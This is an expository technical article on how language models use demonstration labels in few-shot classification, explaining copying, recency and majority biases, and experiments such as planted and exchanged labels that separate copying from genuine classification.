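# Label copying in few-shot classification: when language models take answers from the examples in the prompt, and when those examples distract them

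## Few-shot classification and the routes from prompt to label

Text classification means giving a text one label from a fixed set, such as positive or negative for a film review, or spam or not spam for an email. The traditional way to build a classifier is to train one on thousands of labelled texts. Large language models can do the task with far fewer. They compute how probable each possible next word is after any stretch of text, so a user can write out a few labelled examples, add a new text, and let the model supply the missing label. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested this on a large scale with GPT-3, a model of 175 billion parameters. They called it in-context learning, which means that the model does the task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training.

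Each labelled example in the prompt is a demonstration, and the new text to be classified is the query. Few-shot prompting uses a small number of demonstrations, while zero-shot prompting uses none and usually gives an instruction instead. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognises one it encountered in training. The model may also reuse a label from the prompt and hardly classify the query.

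### One prompt and its score

Here is a complete prompt for film reviews, with four demonstrations and a query.

```
Review: The dialogue is dull and never sharp.
Sentiment: negative

Review: I wanted my money back after an hour.
Sentiment: negative

Review: A clumsy script wastes a good cast.
Sentiment: negative

Review: Warm, funny and beautifully shot.
Sentiment: positive

Review: The dialogue is sharp and never dull.
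Sentiment:
```

The right answer is "positive". The first demonstration has the same seven words as the query in a different order but means the opposite. Three of the four labels are "negative", and the only "positive" comes last.

The text stops after "Sentiment:", and the model gives every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one) a probability of coming next. Suppose it gives "positive" 0.48 and "negative" 0.32, with the remaining 0.20 spread over everything else. The experimenter compares only the two labels, so the answer is "positive", by 60 to 40 after rescaling. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, write the general rule as follows, where C is the set of candidate labels, x₁ to xₖ are the demonstration inputs, y₁ to yₖ their labels, and x the query:

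answer = argmax over y in C of P(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x)

The zero-shot rule is the same but without the demonstrations, so the prediction is argmax over y in C of P(y | x). Some studies report a margin instead of whether the prediction is correct. The margin is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. The invented numbers above give a margin of about 0.4 nats (a nat is the unit of natural logarithms). With a margin of 2 nats, the right label would be about seven times as probable as the wrong one.

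Papers score answers differently, which affects how their results compare. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, count an answer as correct only if the right label is more probable than every other token in the vocabulary. Min and colleagues also use a "channel" method, which puts each label before the query and picks the label that makes the query's text most probable.

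A model's preference for one label word can decide the answer under any rule that compares only the candidate labels. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) showed this by giving GPT-3 one negative and one positive demonstration, followed by "N/A" in place of the query. GPT-3 still scored it 61.8% positive. Calibration corrects the label probabilities for such a preference, which the model shows regardless of the query.

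### Five routes to an answer

The model could arrive at a label for the dialogue review in at least five ways.

It could use prior knowledge. Training text contains a great many reviews, "sharp" dialogue is praise in most of them, and "positive" is the word for praise. The demonstrations then only indicate which task this is and which words to answer with. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call this task recognition and define it by what the model ignores. If only task recognition is at work, then

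P(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = P(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

The answer depends on the set of inputs and the set of labels, but not on how they are paired. If the same four labels are assigned to the four reviews differently, the answer is still "positive". This would explain why Min and colleagues found that random labels reduced performance only slightly. Prior knowledge of label words can also hurt, because it includes a bias toward common words. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-3 chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist" on a topic task with equally frequent classes.

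Second, the model may learn the mapping from inputs to labels from the demonstrations, which Pan and colleagues call task learning. It finds that complaints go with "negative" and praise with "positive", and applies that to the query. With ordinary labels, task learning and prior knowledge give the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei, Lu and colleagues, 2023) separates the two by using flipped and arbitrary labels. Flipped labels swap "positive" and "negative" in the demonstrations, so the prompt contradicts the words' usual meaning. Arbitrary labels, such as "foo" and "bar", have no relation to the task, so the model can only get the mapping from the prompt.

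Pan and colleagues found that even an arbitrary label such as "0" leans towards negative sentiment, so they drew a new assignment of symbols to classes for every prompt. Arbitrary labels also don't prevent a model from using prior knowledge to interpret the query. A model that answers "bar" for the dialogue review must already have learned that sharp dialogue is good, because the prompt supplies only the name of the class.

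The model could instead copy the label of the demonstration most similar to the query. *Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with product reviews. The query says that a player may be "really cool" but is not worth the price, and one of the demonstrations reads "This player is not worth any price." The model answers "great" when that demonstration is labelled "great", and changing the label to "terrible" changes the answer to "terrible".

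A demonstration can resemble the query in wording or in meaning. Here the first demonstration, labelled "negative", is closest in wording, while the last, about the warm and funny film, is arguably closest in meaning. Zhao, Fu and colleagues compared how these two kinds of similarity affect the label a model chooses. They had GPT-4 generate test sentences, each with a paraphrase and a lookalike that had similar wording but a different meaning (such as "truly mesmerizing" and "truly forgettable"), and checked the results by hand. They added a random sentence to each set, then labelled the paraphrase, the lookalike and the random sentence with different arbitrary letters. The models chose the paraphrase's letter somewhat more often than the lookalike's, and both far more often than the random sentence's, so similar wording influenced the answer even when the meaning differed.

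This matters in practice because many systems use retrieved demonstrations, which software picks for each query because their inputs resemble it. A retriever that counted shared words would pick the dull-dialogue review first. Nearest-neighbour classification applies the same idea without a language model. It gives the query the most common label among the most similar labelled examples. If it uses only one neighbour and compares wording, it mislabels the dialogue review.

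The remaining two routes do not depend on the query. One gives the most frequent label in the prompt, here "negative", and the pull towards it is called majority label bias. The other gives the last label, here "positive", and the pull towards it is called recency bias. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues found that a small version of GPT-3 usually gave the last label when, as here, the prompt had three demonstrations of one class followed by one of the other. But Zhao, Fu and colleagues found that almost all their models favoured the label of the first demonstration on an emotion task that the models failed to recognise, when no demonstration was similar to the query.

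The table shows the label each route gives the dialogue review, first with the prompt as written and then after four changes to it. "Nearest" means closest in wording.

| Route | As written | Praise moved to the top | Second and third reviews replaced with praise | Labels flipped | "foo" for negative, "bar" for positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | positive | positive | positive | positive | no answer |
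| Learned mapping | positive | positive | positive | negative | bar |
| Nearest demonstration | negative | negative | negative | positive | foo |
| Most frequent label | negative | negative | positive | positive | foo |
| Latest label | positive | negative | positive | negative | bar |

A model that only repeats the latest label answers correctly on the prompt as written, but incorrectly once the one favourable review is moved to the top. In the flipped column, copying from the nearest demonstration yields "positive", which is also what a model would answer if it ignored the demonstrations and relied on prior knowledge, so this column can't distinguish the two. No single version of the prompt separates all five.

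The list is also incomplete. Zhao, Fu and colleagues noticed that, given three labels in alphabetical order (a, b and c), models tended to continue the series and answer "d".

### Where the routes run together

Real models need not follow one route at a time, and a formula from Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, shows how close some of the routes are. They propose that the model takes a weighted vote over the demonstration labels,

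ŷ = Σ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ) / Σ K(x, xᵢ)

where K(x, xᵢ) measures how similar the query x is to the demonstration input xᵢ. Everything then depends on what K responds to. Suppose it responds to wording, with weights of 0.9 for the dull-dialogue review and 0.1 for each of the others. "Negative" gets 1.1 of the total of 1.2, or 92% of the vote, which is the nearest-demonstration route. Suppose instead that K responds to sentiment, with 0.9 for the warm, funny film and 0.1 for each complaint. Now "positive" wins with 75%, just as a learned mapping would have it. And if K is the same for every demonstration, "negative" wins by three votes to one, which is majority label bias.

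So "it learned the mapping" and "it copied the nearest label" can describe the same computation, with a better measure of similarity in the first case and a worse one in the second. This seems the right way to read much of the evidence, but Han and colleagues acknowledge that the formula has limits. It is a sum, which doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so it cannot produce recency bias. It also doesn't explain why random labels do so little harm.

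### When copying is the right thing to do

Any correct answer to the dialogue prompt repeats a word already in the prompt, so repetition alone is not evidence of a fault. This is especially true when the labels are arbitrary, because a model can do the task only by copying "foo" or "bar" from the prompt.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced what happens in that case in three models of three to four billion parameters. At each label in the prompt, the model stores the class of the preceding sentence alongside the label itself. At the end of the prompt, it matches the query's class against those stored classes and copies the labels that fit, so it is classifying as well as copying. When they replaced a demonstration's sentence with one of the opposite class but kept its label, the margin shifted by 2.87 nats towards the wrong answer. Using a different sentence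 of the same class shifted it by only 0.08 nats, which suggests that the sentence's class mattered and its particular words hardly did.

Label copying is a fault when the model gives a label because it appears in the demonstrations, without using the query's content as the task requires. *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning* (Ali, Wolf and Titov, 2024) describes the same failing as copying answers from the examples instead of learning the pattern beneath them. This kind of copying is a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers in the usual cases without doing the intended task and fails when the cases change. For example, giving the query the label of the most similar review works as long as similar reviews share a sentiment. When they don't, the similar review may become a distractor, a demonstration that changes the model's answer from right to wrong. The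 dull-dialogue review is a distractor only if the model would have answered "positive" without it.

That definition depends on what the task requires, and sometimes the prompt leaves the task in doubt. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave models eight demonstrations, all labelled "cat", and then a description of a dog. The models nearly always answered "cat". This may not be blind copying, because "always answer cat" fits all eight demonstrations, and Liu accepts that on one leading theory of in-context learning such a prompt is strong evidence for that task. The answer is not what the experimenter wanted, but it is harder to say whether it is wrong given the prompt.

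### Looking inside the model

A model's outputs are often consistent with two or three routes, so researchers also examine what happens inside the model between prompt and answer. Nearly all these models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token position and revise it in a series of layers. Within a layer, attention heads are the components that move information from earlier positions to later ones. In the dialogue prompt, the final position initially holds only a colon, so anything the demonstrations contribute to the answer must pass through attention heads. One much-studied type, the induction head, finds an earlier match for the current context and copies what followed it.

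The logit lens shows which answer the model would give if it stopped at an intermediate layer. It applies the model's last step, which turns numbers into word probabilities, to the numbers at that layer. Zhao, Fu and colleagues used it to look for task recognition. In a prompt pairing France with Paris and Germany with Berlin, they applied the lens at the position of "Berlin" and found that "capital" ranked first at layer 17. After they replaced the two cities with "bar" and "foo", "capital" did not rank near the top at any layer.

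The lens shows what an observer can read at a layer, which may differ from what the model later uses. Activation patching tests directly what the model uses, by moving an internal activation from one run into another to see how much of a behaviour it carries. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method as three runs. For the dialogue review, the experimenter would run the prompt as written and save the activations, then run a twin prompt in which the first label is "positive", and finally run the twin again with one head's output taken from the first run. If the label probabilities move back towards those of the first run, that head carries information about the changed label. The results depend on the choice of twin, and some effects were two to five times as large when Zhang and Nanda scrambled a prompt with random noise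 instead of swapping in a comparable word.

Ablation switches a component off. Gao and Gao replace a head's output with its average over many prompts, while Liu sets the output to zero. Patching can show that a component is enough to shift the answer, and ablation can show whether the component is necessary for it. When several components do the same job, one of them may pass one test and fail the other.

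The kind of model also matters. A base model has been trained only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on tasks phrased as instructions, often with demonstrations. Wei and colleagues compared both kinds in Google's PaLM family and found that instruction tuning made the models better at using arbitrary labels but less likely to follow flipped ones. It strengthened both their ability to learn a mapping from the prompt and their use of prior knowledge, but it strengthened the use of prior knowledge more. A base model and its instruction-tuned version can therefore take different routes from the same prompt to a label. The detailed studies of model internals by Gao and Gao and by Liu are mostly on base models with eight billion parameters or fewer.

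## How researchers tell copying from classification

It can be hard to tell whether a model copied its answer from a demonstration. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a task that sorts sentences from party manifestos into 49 policy categories. The query is "As the economy improves, Plaid Cymru believes that everyone should benefit", and the correct label is "market regulation". The prompt contains eight retrieved demonstrations, with the most similar to the query first. Mistral-7B answered "economic growth", the label of the first demonstration, a sentence about wanting a successful economy for Wales. The model may have copied that label, but the query also mentions an improving economy, so the model could easily have chosen the same answer from the category names alone.

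Correct answers are even less useful for telling copying from classification, because the written definitions, the label names and the demonstrations normally all agree. Mishra and colleagues therefore change the prompt so that these sources disagree, then check which one the answers follow. They caution that a match shows only which source the answer agrees with, not what caused it inside the model.

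### Counting copying errors

Ali and colleagues call an answer ŷ a copying error if it is wrong and also appears among the demonstration labels:

ŷ ≠ y and ŷ ∈ S, where S = {y₁, …, yₖ}

In one example, the model counts the vowels in a word. The prompt contains the examples "Dolphin → 2" and "Beautiful → 5", followed by "Octopus", for which the right answer is 3. Answering 2 or 5 would be a copying error, while 4 would be an ordinary mistake.

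For most classification prompts, this definition cannot distinguish copying from other errors. In the film-review prompt, the demonstration labels include both "positive" and "negative", so the only possible error, "negative", counts as a copying error whatever its cause. The model may have misread "never dull", and might make the same mistake without any demonstrations. If the answer must come from a closed set of labels and all of them appear in the prompt, ŷ ∈ S is always true. Copying errors then make up 100% of errors for every model, including one that never copies. The count also leaves out copying that gives the right answer. With two balanced classes, a model that only repeats the last label is right about half the time.

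Both problems shrink when the right answer is missing from the prompt. Ali and colleagues left it out of the vowel-counting prompts they used to find neurons to prune. Each prompt had two demonstrations, whose counts differed from each other and from the query's. Counts ran from 1 to 8, which leaves seven wrong answers, two of them in the prompt. If a model's errors fell evenly on those seven, 2/7, or about 29%, would match a demonstration's label by chance. For Llama 3 8B, the share with two demonstrations was 50%. However, wrong guesses probably cluster around common vowel counts, which are also likely to appear in the demonstrations, so the true chance level may be above 29%. A better baseline would be how often the model gives the same wrong count when the demonstrations have other labels. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that some of the errors counted as copying may have other causes,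 such as recognising the wrong pattern.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, use a similar control. They distinguish extractive tasks, in which the answer is in the prompt, from abstractive ones, in which the model has to produce it, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing those of Greece and China. But some abstractive tasks have so few possible answers that the right one often appears in the demonstrations anyway. Their "target-excluded" prompts therefore include only demonstrations whose answers differ from the query's. If a model scores lower on these than on ordinary prompts, some of its ordinary score probably came from copying answers from the demonstrations.

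Leaving the right label out of the demonstrations doesn't help much when there are only two classes. Every demonstration then has the wrong label, so any error still counts as copying. The prompt also becomes like Liu's eight "cat" demonstrations, which can reasonably be read as a task where the answer is always the same. Counting copying errors is informative only if the demonstrations omit both the right label and at least one wrong label that the model could give.

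### Planting and exchanging labels

A more direct test is to plant a wrong label on one demonstration, usually the one most similar to the query, and leave the others correct. If w is the planted label, the effect is

P(ŷ = w | nearest demonstration labelled w) − P(ŷ = w | nearest demonstration labelled correctly)

The second term is the baseline, the model's error rate when all the labels in the prompt are correct. Suppose a model calls 15% of favourable reviews negative under that condition, and 40% after the experimenter changes the nearest label to "negative". The changed label accounts for 25 percentage points of the errors, and the model would have made the other 15 anyway.

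Other experiments change all the labels. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) uses a permutation σ of the classes. For example, every sports article might be labelled business and every business article science. Accuracy falls whether the model follows these labels or becomes confused and guesses, so the study also measures a "permuted score", the share of queries x for which the model answers σ(class of x). Random guessing would score 1 divided by the number of labels. If accuracy dropped to 20% with five labels, a permuted score of 20% would suggest guessing, while 75% would show that the model was following the permutation. With only two labels, the score adds no information because it equals 100% minus accuracy.

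*Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (2024) instead replaces each label with a randomly chosen wrong one. With two classes, this is the same as flipping the labels. With five, sports articles can get any of four wrong labels, so the prompt no longer contains a consistent mapping. A model that learns mappings could follow a consistent permutation of the labels but not random wrong ones, while a model that copies the nearest label would be misled by both.

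Mishra and colleagues exchange just two labels, such as "protest" and "rally", and keep the query, the demonstration texts and their order the same. They then calculate a switch rate:

switch rate = answers that move to the other label of the pair / answers that were in the pair before the exchange

If 200 queries received one of the two labels before the demonstration labels were exchanged and 120 of them then receive the other, the switch rate is 60%. A model that ignores demonstration labels would score 0%, as long as it always gives its most probable answer. A model that picks between the two labels at random would score 50%, so to interpret a middling rate, researchers also need to measure how often answers change when the demonstration labels stay the same.

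Min and colleagues vary the percentage of correct labels in the demonstrations from 0 to 100 to see how much accuracy depends on it. The shape of the resulting curve could also help to show how a model reaches its answers. Take a two-class task in which the nearest demonstration always belongs to the query's class. If a model copied the nearest label, its accuracy would equal the percentage of correct labels, so the curve would rise in a straight line. If it worked out the mapping from all the demonstrations, its accuracy should stay high while most labels are correct, then drop steeply around 50%. If it relied on prior knowledge, the curve would be flat.

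### The last label and the missing label

Recency bias is easy to measure. Rostami (2026), in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, defines a "copy rate" for image classification that works equally well for text:

copy rate = P(ŷ = yₖ)

Here yₖ is the label of the last demonstration. The calculation doesn't require the right answers, so it can be used on unlabelled data. But a match is often a coincidence. With two balanced classes and a last label chosen at random, even a perfect classifier matches that label half the time, so a 60% match rate is only 10 points above chance. With four balanced classes, chance is 25%, and the same rate would be 35 points above it.

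The excess understates how often the model copies, because some copied answers would have matched anyway. Suppose the model copies the last label in a fraction λ of cases and otherwise answers independently of it. With two classes,

0.60 = λ + (1 − λ) × 0.50

so λ is 0.20, and the model copies one answer in five. Sample size matters too. With 100 queries, the standard error around 50% is 5 points, so a 10-point excess is two standard errors. With 25 queries it is only one.

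The 50% baseline also depends on the last label being random. Some systems put the most similar demonstration last, so the last label is often correct. If it is correct 70% of the time, a perfect classifier has a copy rate of 70%. Majority label bias causes a similar problem when label counts are unequal. If three of four demonstrations share a label and their order is random, a model that always gives the most frequent label matches the last one 75% of the time. Researchers can avoid both problems by using equal label counts and ordering the demonstrations randomly.

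Researchers can also leave a label out of the demonstrations and measure how much its probability falls. If the probability of the right label drops from 0.40 to 0.10 when its demonstrations are replaced with those of other labels, the loss is log(0.40/0.10), or about 1.4 nats. Some of this loss may occur because the prompt no longer shows that the label is allowed. Including an instruction that lists all the permitted labels in both prompts removes that explanation. Researchers can then compare the label's probability with its zero-shot probability. If it is now lower than it was with no demonstrations, the remaining demonstrations are making the model less likely to choose that label.

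### Comparing answers with a vote and with zero-shot

Researchers can also give the same demonstrations to a nearest-neighbour classifier and compare its answers with the model's. The two will often agree simply because both are right. With two classes, if each is right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of queries. Real agreement would be higher even without copying, since some texts are difficult for any method. Queries that the nearest-neighbour classifier gets wrong are the most useful, because they show whether the model makes the same mistake.

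Mishra and colleagues take a vote by choosing the most common label among the retrieved demonstrations and breaking ties by total similarity. All of these demonstrations are in the prompt, so unless there is a tie, the vote gives the prompt's most frequent label. Agreement with this kind of vote could therefore reflect majority label bias as easily as copying from similar texts. In the Plaid Cymru prompt, "equality" and "civic mindedness" each appear twice and the other four labels once. "Equality" wins the tie because its two demonstrations are more similar to the query, so Mistral's answer matches the nearest demonstration but not the vote.

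Wang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vote*, give closer demonstrations more weight. They also measure label consensus, the share of the k demonstrations that have the most common label:

consensus = (1/k) × max over c of (number of demonstrations labelled c)

With eight demonstrations, a 7–1 split gives a consensus of 7/8 and a 4–4 split gives 4/8. When consensus is high, most of the prompt's labels favor one answer, so the model's agreement with the vote is weak evidence of which label it followed. Wang and colleagues then count two kinds of disagreement. B is the share of queries that the model gets right and the vote gets wrong, and H is the reverse. The model's accuracy minus the vote's is B − H. If B and H are both 10%, the model is exactly as accurate as the vote, yet in a two-class task it disagrees with the vote on a fifth of the queries. Equal accuracy is therefore not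 evidence that the model is copying the vote's answer.

The same arithmetic applies to comparisons with zero-shot prompts, where H is the share of answers that change from right to wrong when the demonstrations are added. Suppose accuracy rises from 80% to 82%. Out of every hundred answers, the demonstrations may have corrected two and spoiled none, or corrected twelve and spoiled ten. Only the second case involves distractors, but both give the same result in an accuracy comparison like the one in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*

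Some answers would also change from right to wrong by chance. If two prompts each gave 80% accuracy with unrelated errors, 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of answers would go from right to wrong and another 16% from wrong to right. In practice errors overlap, so the figure would be lower. Researchers can estimate it by rewording the zero-shot instruction and counting how many right answers become wrong. To test whether a particular demonstration is a distractor, they can remove it and see whether the right answer returns.

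### What each route predicts

The table shows the results expected from a model that only copies or only classifies, in a task with two balanced classes. In the row where the examples leave out one label, the instruction still lists both.

| Test | Prior knowledge | Learned mapping | Nearest demonstration | Most frequent label | Latest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label planted on the nearest demonstration | no change | little change | gives the planted label | changes only if the majority changes | changes only if the nearest is last |
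| Match with a random last label | 50% | 50% | about 50% | 50%, or more if counts are unequal | 100% |
| All labels exchanged | keeps the old answer | switches | switches | switches if counts are unequal | switches |
| Right label left out | can still give it | no clear prediction | never gives it | never gives it | never gives it |
| Queries that an unweighted vote gets wrong | often right | often right | right only if the nearest label is | wrong | right only if the last label is |
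| Right-to-wrong changes from zero-shot | few | few if the labels are correct | when the nearest label is wrong | when the majority label is wrong | when the last label is wrong |

Swapping all the labels separates prior knowledge from the other four routes, but it doesn't separate those four from each other, because the model's answer should switch under all of them. A high switch rate could therefore come from a model that has learned the new mapping or from one that copies the nearest or last label. Tests with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" have the same weakness, because a model can score well above chance by copying the label of the nearest demonstration if similar texts usually belong to the same class.

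To distinguish learning from copying, an experimenter needs a query whose most similarly worded demonstration belongs to the other class, such as the dialogue review. Suppose the prompt contains two complaints labelled "foo" and two favourable reviews labelled "bar", with the dull-dialogue complaint first and the other complaint last. A model that copies the label of either the most similar or the last demonstration would answer "foo". Both labels appear equally often, and prior knowledge gives no reason to prefer either word, so only a model that has learned the mapping should answer "bar". The experimenter would also use many such queries and swap the two words in half the prompts, in case the model prefers "bar".

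This design can't rule out that the model copies the label of the demonstration nearest in meaning, since that demonstration would be a favourable review. But a model whose measure of similarity responds to sentiment is already classifying the review, as the weighted-vote formula showed.

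## Experiments that change or plant demonstration labels

If a language model copies its answers from the demonstrations, wrong labels in the prompt should produce wrong answers. Min and colleagues ran the best-known test of this, using six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters and up to 26 datasets. They put 16 randomly chosen training examples in each prompt and replaced their labels with random ones from the task's label set, which makes about half the labels wrong in a two-class task. Performance fell by only 0 to 5 points, depending on the model, and by 2.6 points on average in classification. When every label was wrong, the classification performance of GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, fell by nearly 10 points but was still better than with no demonstrations.

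This seems to count against copying. Suppose a model copies the label of one demonstration on a fraction λ of queries, and its other answers don't depend on the labels at all. If that demonstration belongs to the query's class with probability q, then in a two-class task

loss of accuracy from random labels = λ × (q − 0.5)

With q at 0.9, a loss of 2.6 points means that the model copies on only 6.5% of queries. But Min and colleagues drew their demonstrations at random, so even the nearest one may have had little in common with the query, and q may have been lower. With q at 0.6, the same loss means copying on 26% of queries. With q at 0.5, randomizing the labels doesn't lower accuracy however often the model copies, because the original labels didn't help predict the answer either. When the classes are balanced, q is 0.5 for copying the latest label or the most frequent one, so this experiment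 can hardly detect recency bias or majority label bias.

A label copied from an unrelated demonstration is wrong half the time, so high accuracy limits how often a model can be copying such labels. On customer reviews of products, GPT-J reached 84.4% accuracy when the demonstrations had correct labels, so it could have copied labels from unrelated demonstrations on at most 31% of queries.

### Tasks and models where random labels matter

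The small average loss also depends on the choice of tasks and scores. In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment on 17 classification datasets with GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters. They fitted a straight line to accuracy against the percentage of correct labels. On average, accuracy fell by about 0.3 points for each percentage point of labels made wrong. At that rate, random labels in a two-class task, about half of them wrong, would lower accuracy by about 15 points. The slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815 on a hate speech dataset. It was shallow mainly on tasks that the models could barely do even with correct labels, so wrong labels could not reduce accuracy much. Channel scoring and a more detailed task description also made the slope shallower.

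Some of this sensitivity may come from label copying. If nine in ten demonstrations are labelled "harmless", flipping every label makes "hate" the most frequent one, and majority label bias alone could then lower accuracy. But the change in label counts explains only part of the effect. When Yoo and colleagues balanced the demonstration labels for such imbalanced datasets, the slope became shallower but was still 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for GPT-NeoX.

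*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) tested Llama and Falcon models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, with as many demonstrations as would fit in the prompt. Random labels lowered Llama 2 70B's accuracy by 34.8 points on SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), 24.4 points on AG News (four news topics), and only 3.6 points on MRPC (whether two sentences are paraphrases).

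Kossen and colleagues also measured the log-probability of the right label, which nearly always fell if the model could do the task at all. Accuracy can miss this drop, because a model that lowers the probability of the correct label "positive" from 0.95 to 0.60 still gets the answer right. They think this is one reason Min and colleagues found so little effect, along with the fixed number of 16 demonstrations, the mostly small models and the tasks on which performance was close to guessing.

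None of this shows that the models were copying single labels, and one result suggests otherwise. When Kossen and colleagues randomised more and more of the SST-2 labels, Llama 2 70B's accuracy stayed roughly level until 60% of them were random, meaning about 30% were wrong. This fits a mapping learned from many demonstrations better than copying from one.

### Demonstrations that resemble the query

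Lyu and colleagues repeated the random-label comparison using GPT-J with channel scoring on three sets of reviews. They either drew the demonstrations at random or retrieved the ones nearest to the query using SimCSE, a program that turns sentences into vectors so that sentences with similar meanings lie close together. Random labels again did little harm when the demonstrations were drawn at random, but they did much more harm when the demonstrations were the nearest ones.

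In the formula, retrieval could cause this by raising either q or λ. It could raise q because similar reviews more often share a sentiment, and random labels would then lower accuracy more even if the model copied no more often than before. It could raise λ because the model copies more readily from texts that resemble the query.

Another comparison by Lyu and colleagues helps to separate how often a model copies a label from how often the copied label is right. They took sentences from a large collection of unlabelled text and gave them random labels, so a copied label was right half the time whatever the sentence. They picked the sentences either at random or for their similarity to the query. GPT-J's accuracy was 77.8% with random sentences and 62.1% with similar ones on customer reviews, and 78.6% and 67.8% on SST-2. Since a copied label was equally likely to be right in both conditions,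 the most likely explanation is that the model copied more often when the sentences were similar. But on Amazon reviews the two conditions differed by only 0.2 points, and GPT-NeoX with direct scoring did slightly better on customer reviews with the similar sentences.

### A copy of the query with the wrong label

The most extreme version of this test puts the query itself among the demonstrations. Lyu and colleagues did this with customer reviews, giving the copy of the query either a correct or an incorrect label. GPT-J's answer matched the copy's label 90.8% of the time when that label was right and 73.9% of the time when it was wrong. The figures for GPT-NeoX were 94.2% and 81.7%.

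Only the wrong-label results are strong evidence of copying. When the duplicate has the right label, every correct answer counts as a match, and GPT-J already gets 84.4% of these reviews right with ordinary demonstrations. The duplicate raises that by only about 6 points. Matching a wrong-label duplicate is always an error, and adding one raised GPT-J's error rate by about 58 points from the 15.6% it had with ordinary demonstrations.

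The size of the excess depends on which error rate is subtracted from the error rate with a wrongly labelled duplicate (73.9% for GPT-J and 81.7% for GPT-NeoX). The rates subtracted in the table are for the same dataset with channel scoring.

| Compared with | GPT-J errors | GPT-J excess | GPT-NeoX errors | GPT-NeoX excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random demonstrations, correct labels | 15.6% | 58.3 points | 14.5% | 67.2 points |
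| Random demonstrations, random labels | 17.7% | 56.2 points | 21.9% | 59.8 points |
| Similar sentences, random labels | 37.9% | 36.0 points | 37.6% | 44.1 points |
| Duplicate with the right label | 9.2% | 64.7 points | 5.8% | 75.9 points |

The excess is still 36 points for GPT-J and 44 for GPT-NeoX in the comparison least favourable to the copying explanation. The last row shows the planted-label effect as defined in the previous section, because only the duplicate's label changes. GPT-J would produce both of its match rates if it copied the duplicate's label on about 65% of queries and got about a quarter of the others wrong.

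This copying may not be a fault. When a prompt labels a review "terrible" and then asks about the same review, the label strongly suggests the expected answer, and a person might well repeat it. Real prompts seldom include the query among the demonstrations, so these rates are better read as an upper limit on how much one demonstration can influence the answer.

Channel scoring rates each label by how probable it makes the query's text. This may also exaggerate label copying, because that exact text already follows one of the labels in the prompt. A model that tends to repeat earlier text could favour that label without classifying the review.

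### Synonyms and neighbouring sentences

Lyu and colleagues then tried to prevent the copying, which further tests whether it was causing the errors. They started with the method just described, in which software retrieves similar unlabelled sentences and gives them random labels. With GPT-J and channel scoring, this method averaged 58.5% on six datasets. The same model averaged 61.0% with no demonstrations, so adding these demonstrations lowered its average score.

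Z-ICL replaces each retrieved sentence with the one next to it in the original text, which tends to have the same subject and style but is less like the query. It also replaces the labels with synonyms, so the demonstrations might say "good" and "bad" while the model has to choose between "great" and "terrible". With both changes, the average rose to 65.8%.

The labels were random before and after, so the improvement can't come from more accurate labels. It fits with the model having copied labels from demonstrations that resembled the test input. The neighbouring sentences are weaker evidence of copying than the synonyms, because they also make the demonstrations more varied, which might help for other reasons. Picking sentences at random from the 4,096 nearest also worked well.

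Using synonyms changes the labels but not the sentences. The synonyms helped most with the nearest sentences and least with the neighbouring ones. This fits the copying explanation, since there is less copying to prevent when the sentences don't closely resemble the test input. Random English words also worked better as labels than the original words, although they give the model less information about the task. Synonyms worked better still, presumably because they keep that information while removing the exact words the model could copy.

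The table shows accuracy before and after both changes for each model and scoring method.

| Model and scoring | Customer reviews, before | Customer reviews, after | Six datasets, before | Six datasets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, channel | 62.1% | 80.1% | 58.5% | 65.8% |
| GPT-J, direct | 65.2% | 78.8% | 59.9% | 61.6% |
| GPT-NeoX, channel | 62.4% | 79.0% | 55.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-NeoX, direct | 76.2% | 91.4% | 62.2% | 65.4% |

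On customer reviews the gain is 14 to 18 points in every row, so it doesn't depend on channel scoring. The six-dataset average rises by about 7 points with channel scoring but by only 2 or 3 with direct scoring. Much of that difference comes from a tweet classification task, where GPT-J with direct scoring fell from 32.3% to 20.5%, so the changes can also do harm. The 7-point average gain shouldn't be taken as typical of ordinary prompting.

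### Repeating the query once or four times

Kossen and colleagues also put the query among the demonstrations, but they reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that in-context learning is not a nearest-neighbour classifier and that a single demonstration has limited influence. They used SST-2 prompts with ten demonstrations, direct scoring and a range of Llama and Falcon models. One repetition of the query raised accuracy when the labels were flipped or arbitrary, but not when they were ordinary. If the models had simply looked up the matching demonstration, one repetition would have made them perfectly accurate. It did not in any of the three cases, although four repetitions did.

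The two sets of results are compatible, because neither study found perfect copying from one example. GPT-J also failed to copy a duplicate's wrong label about a quarter of the time. Kossen and colleagues rule out only a strict rule of always giving the nearest label. Both studies are consistent with a strong but imperfect tendency to give that label.

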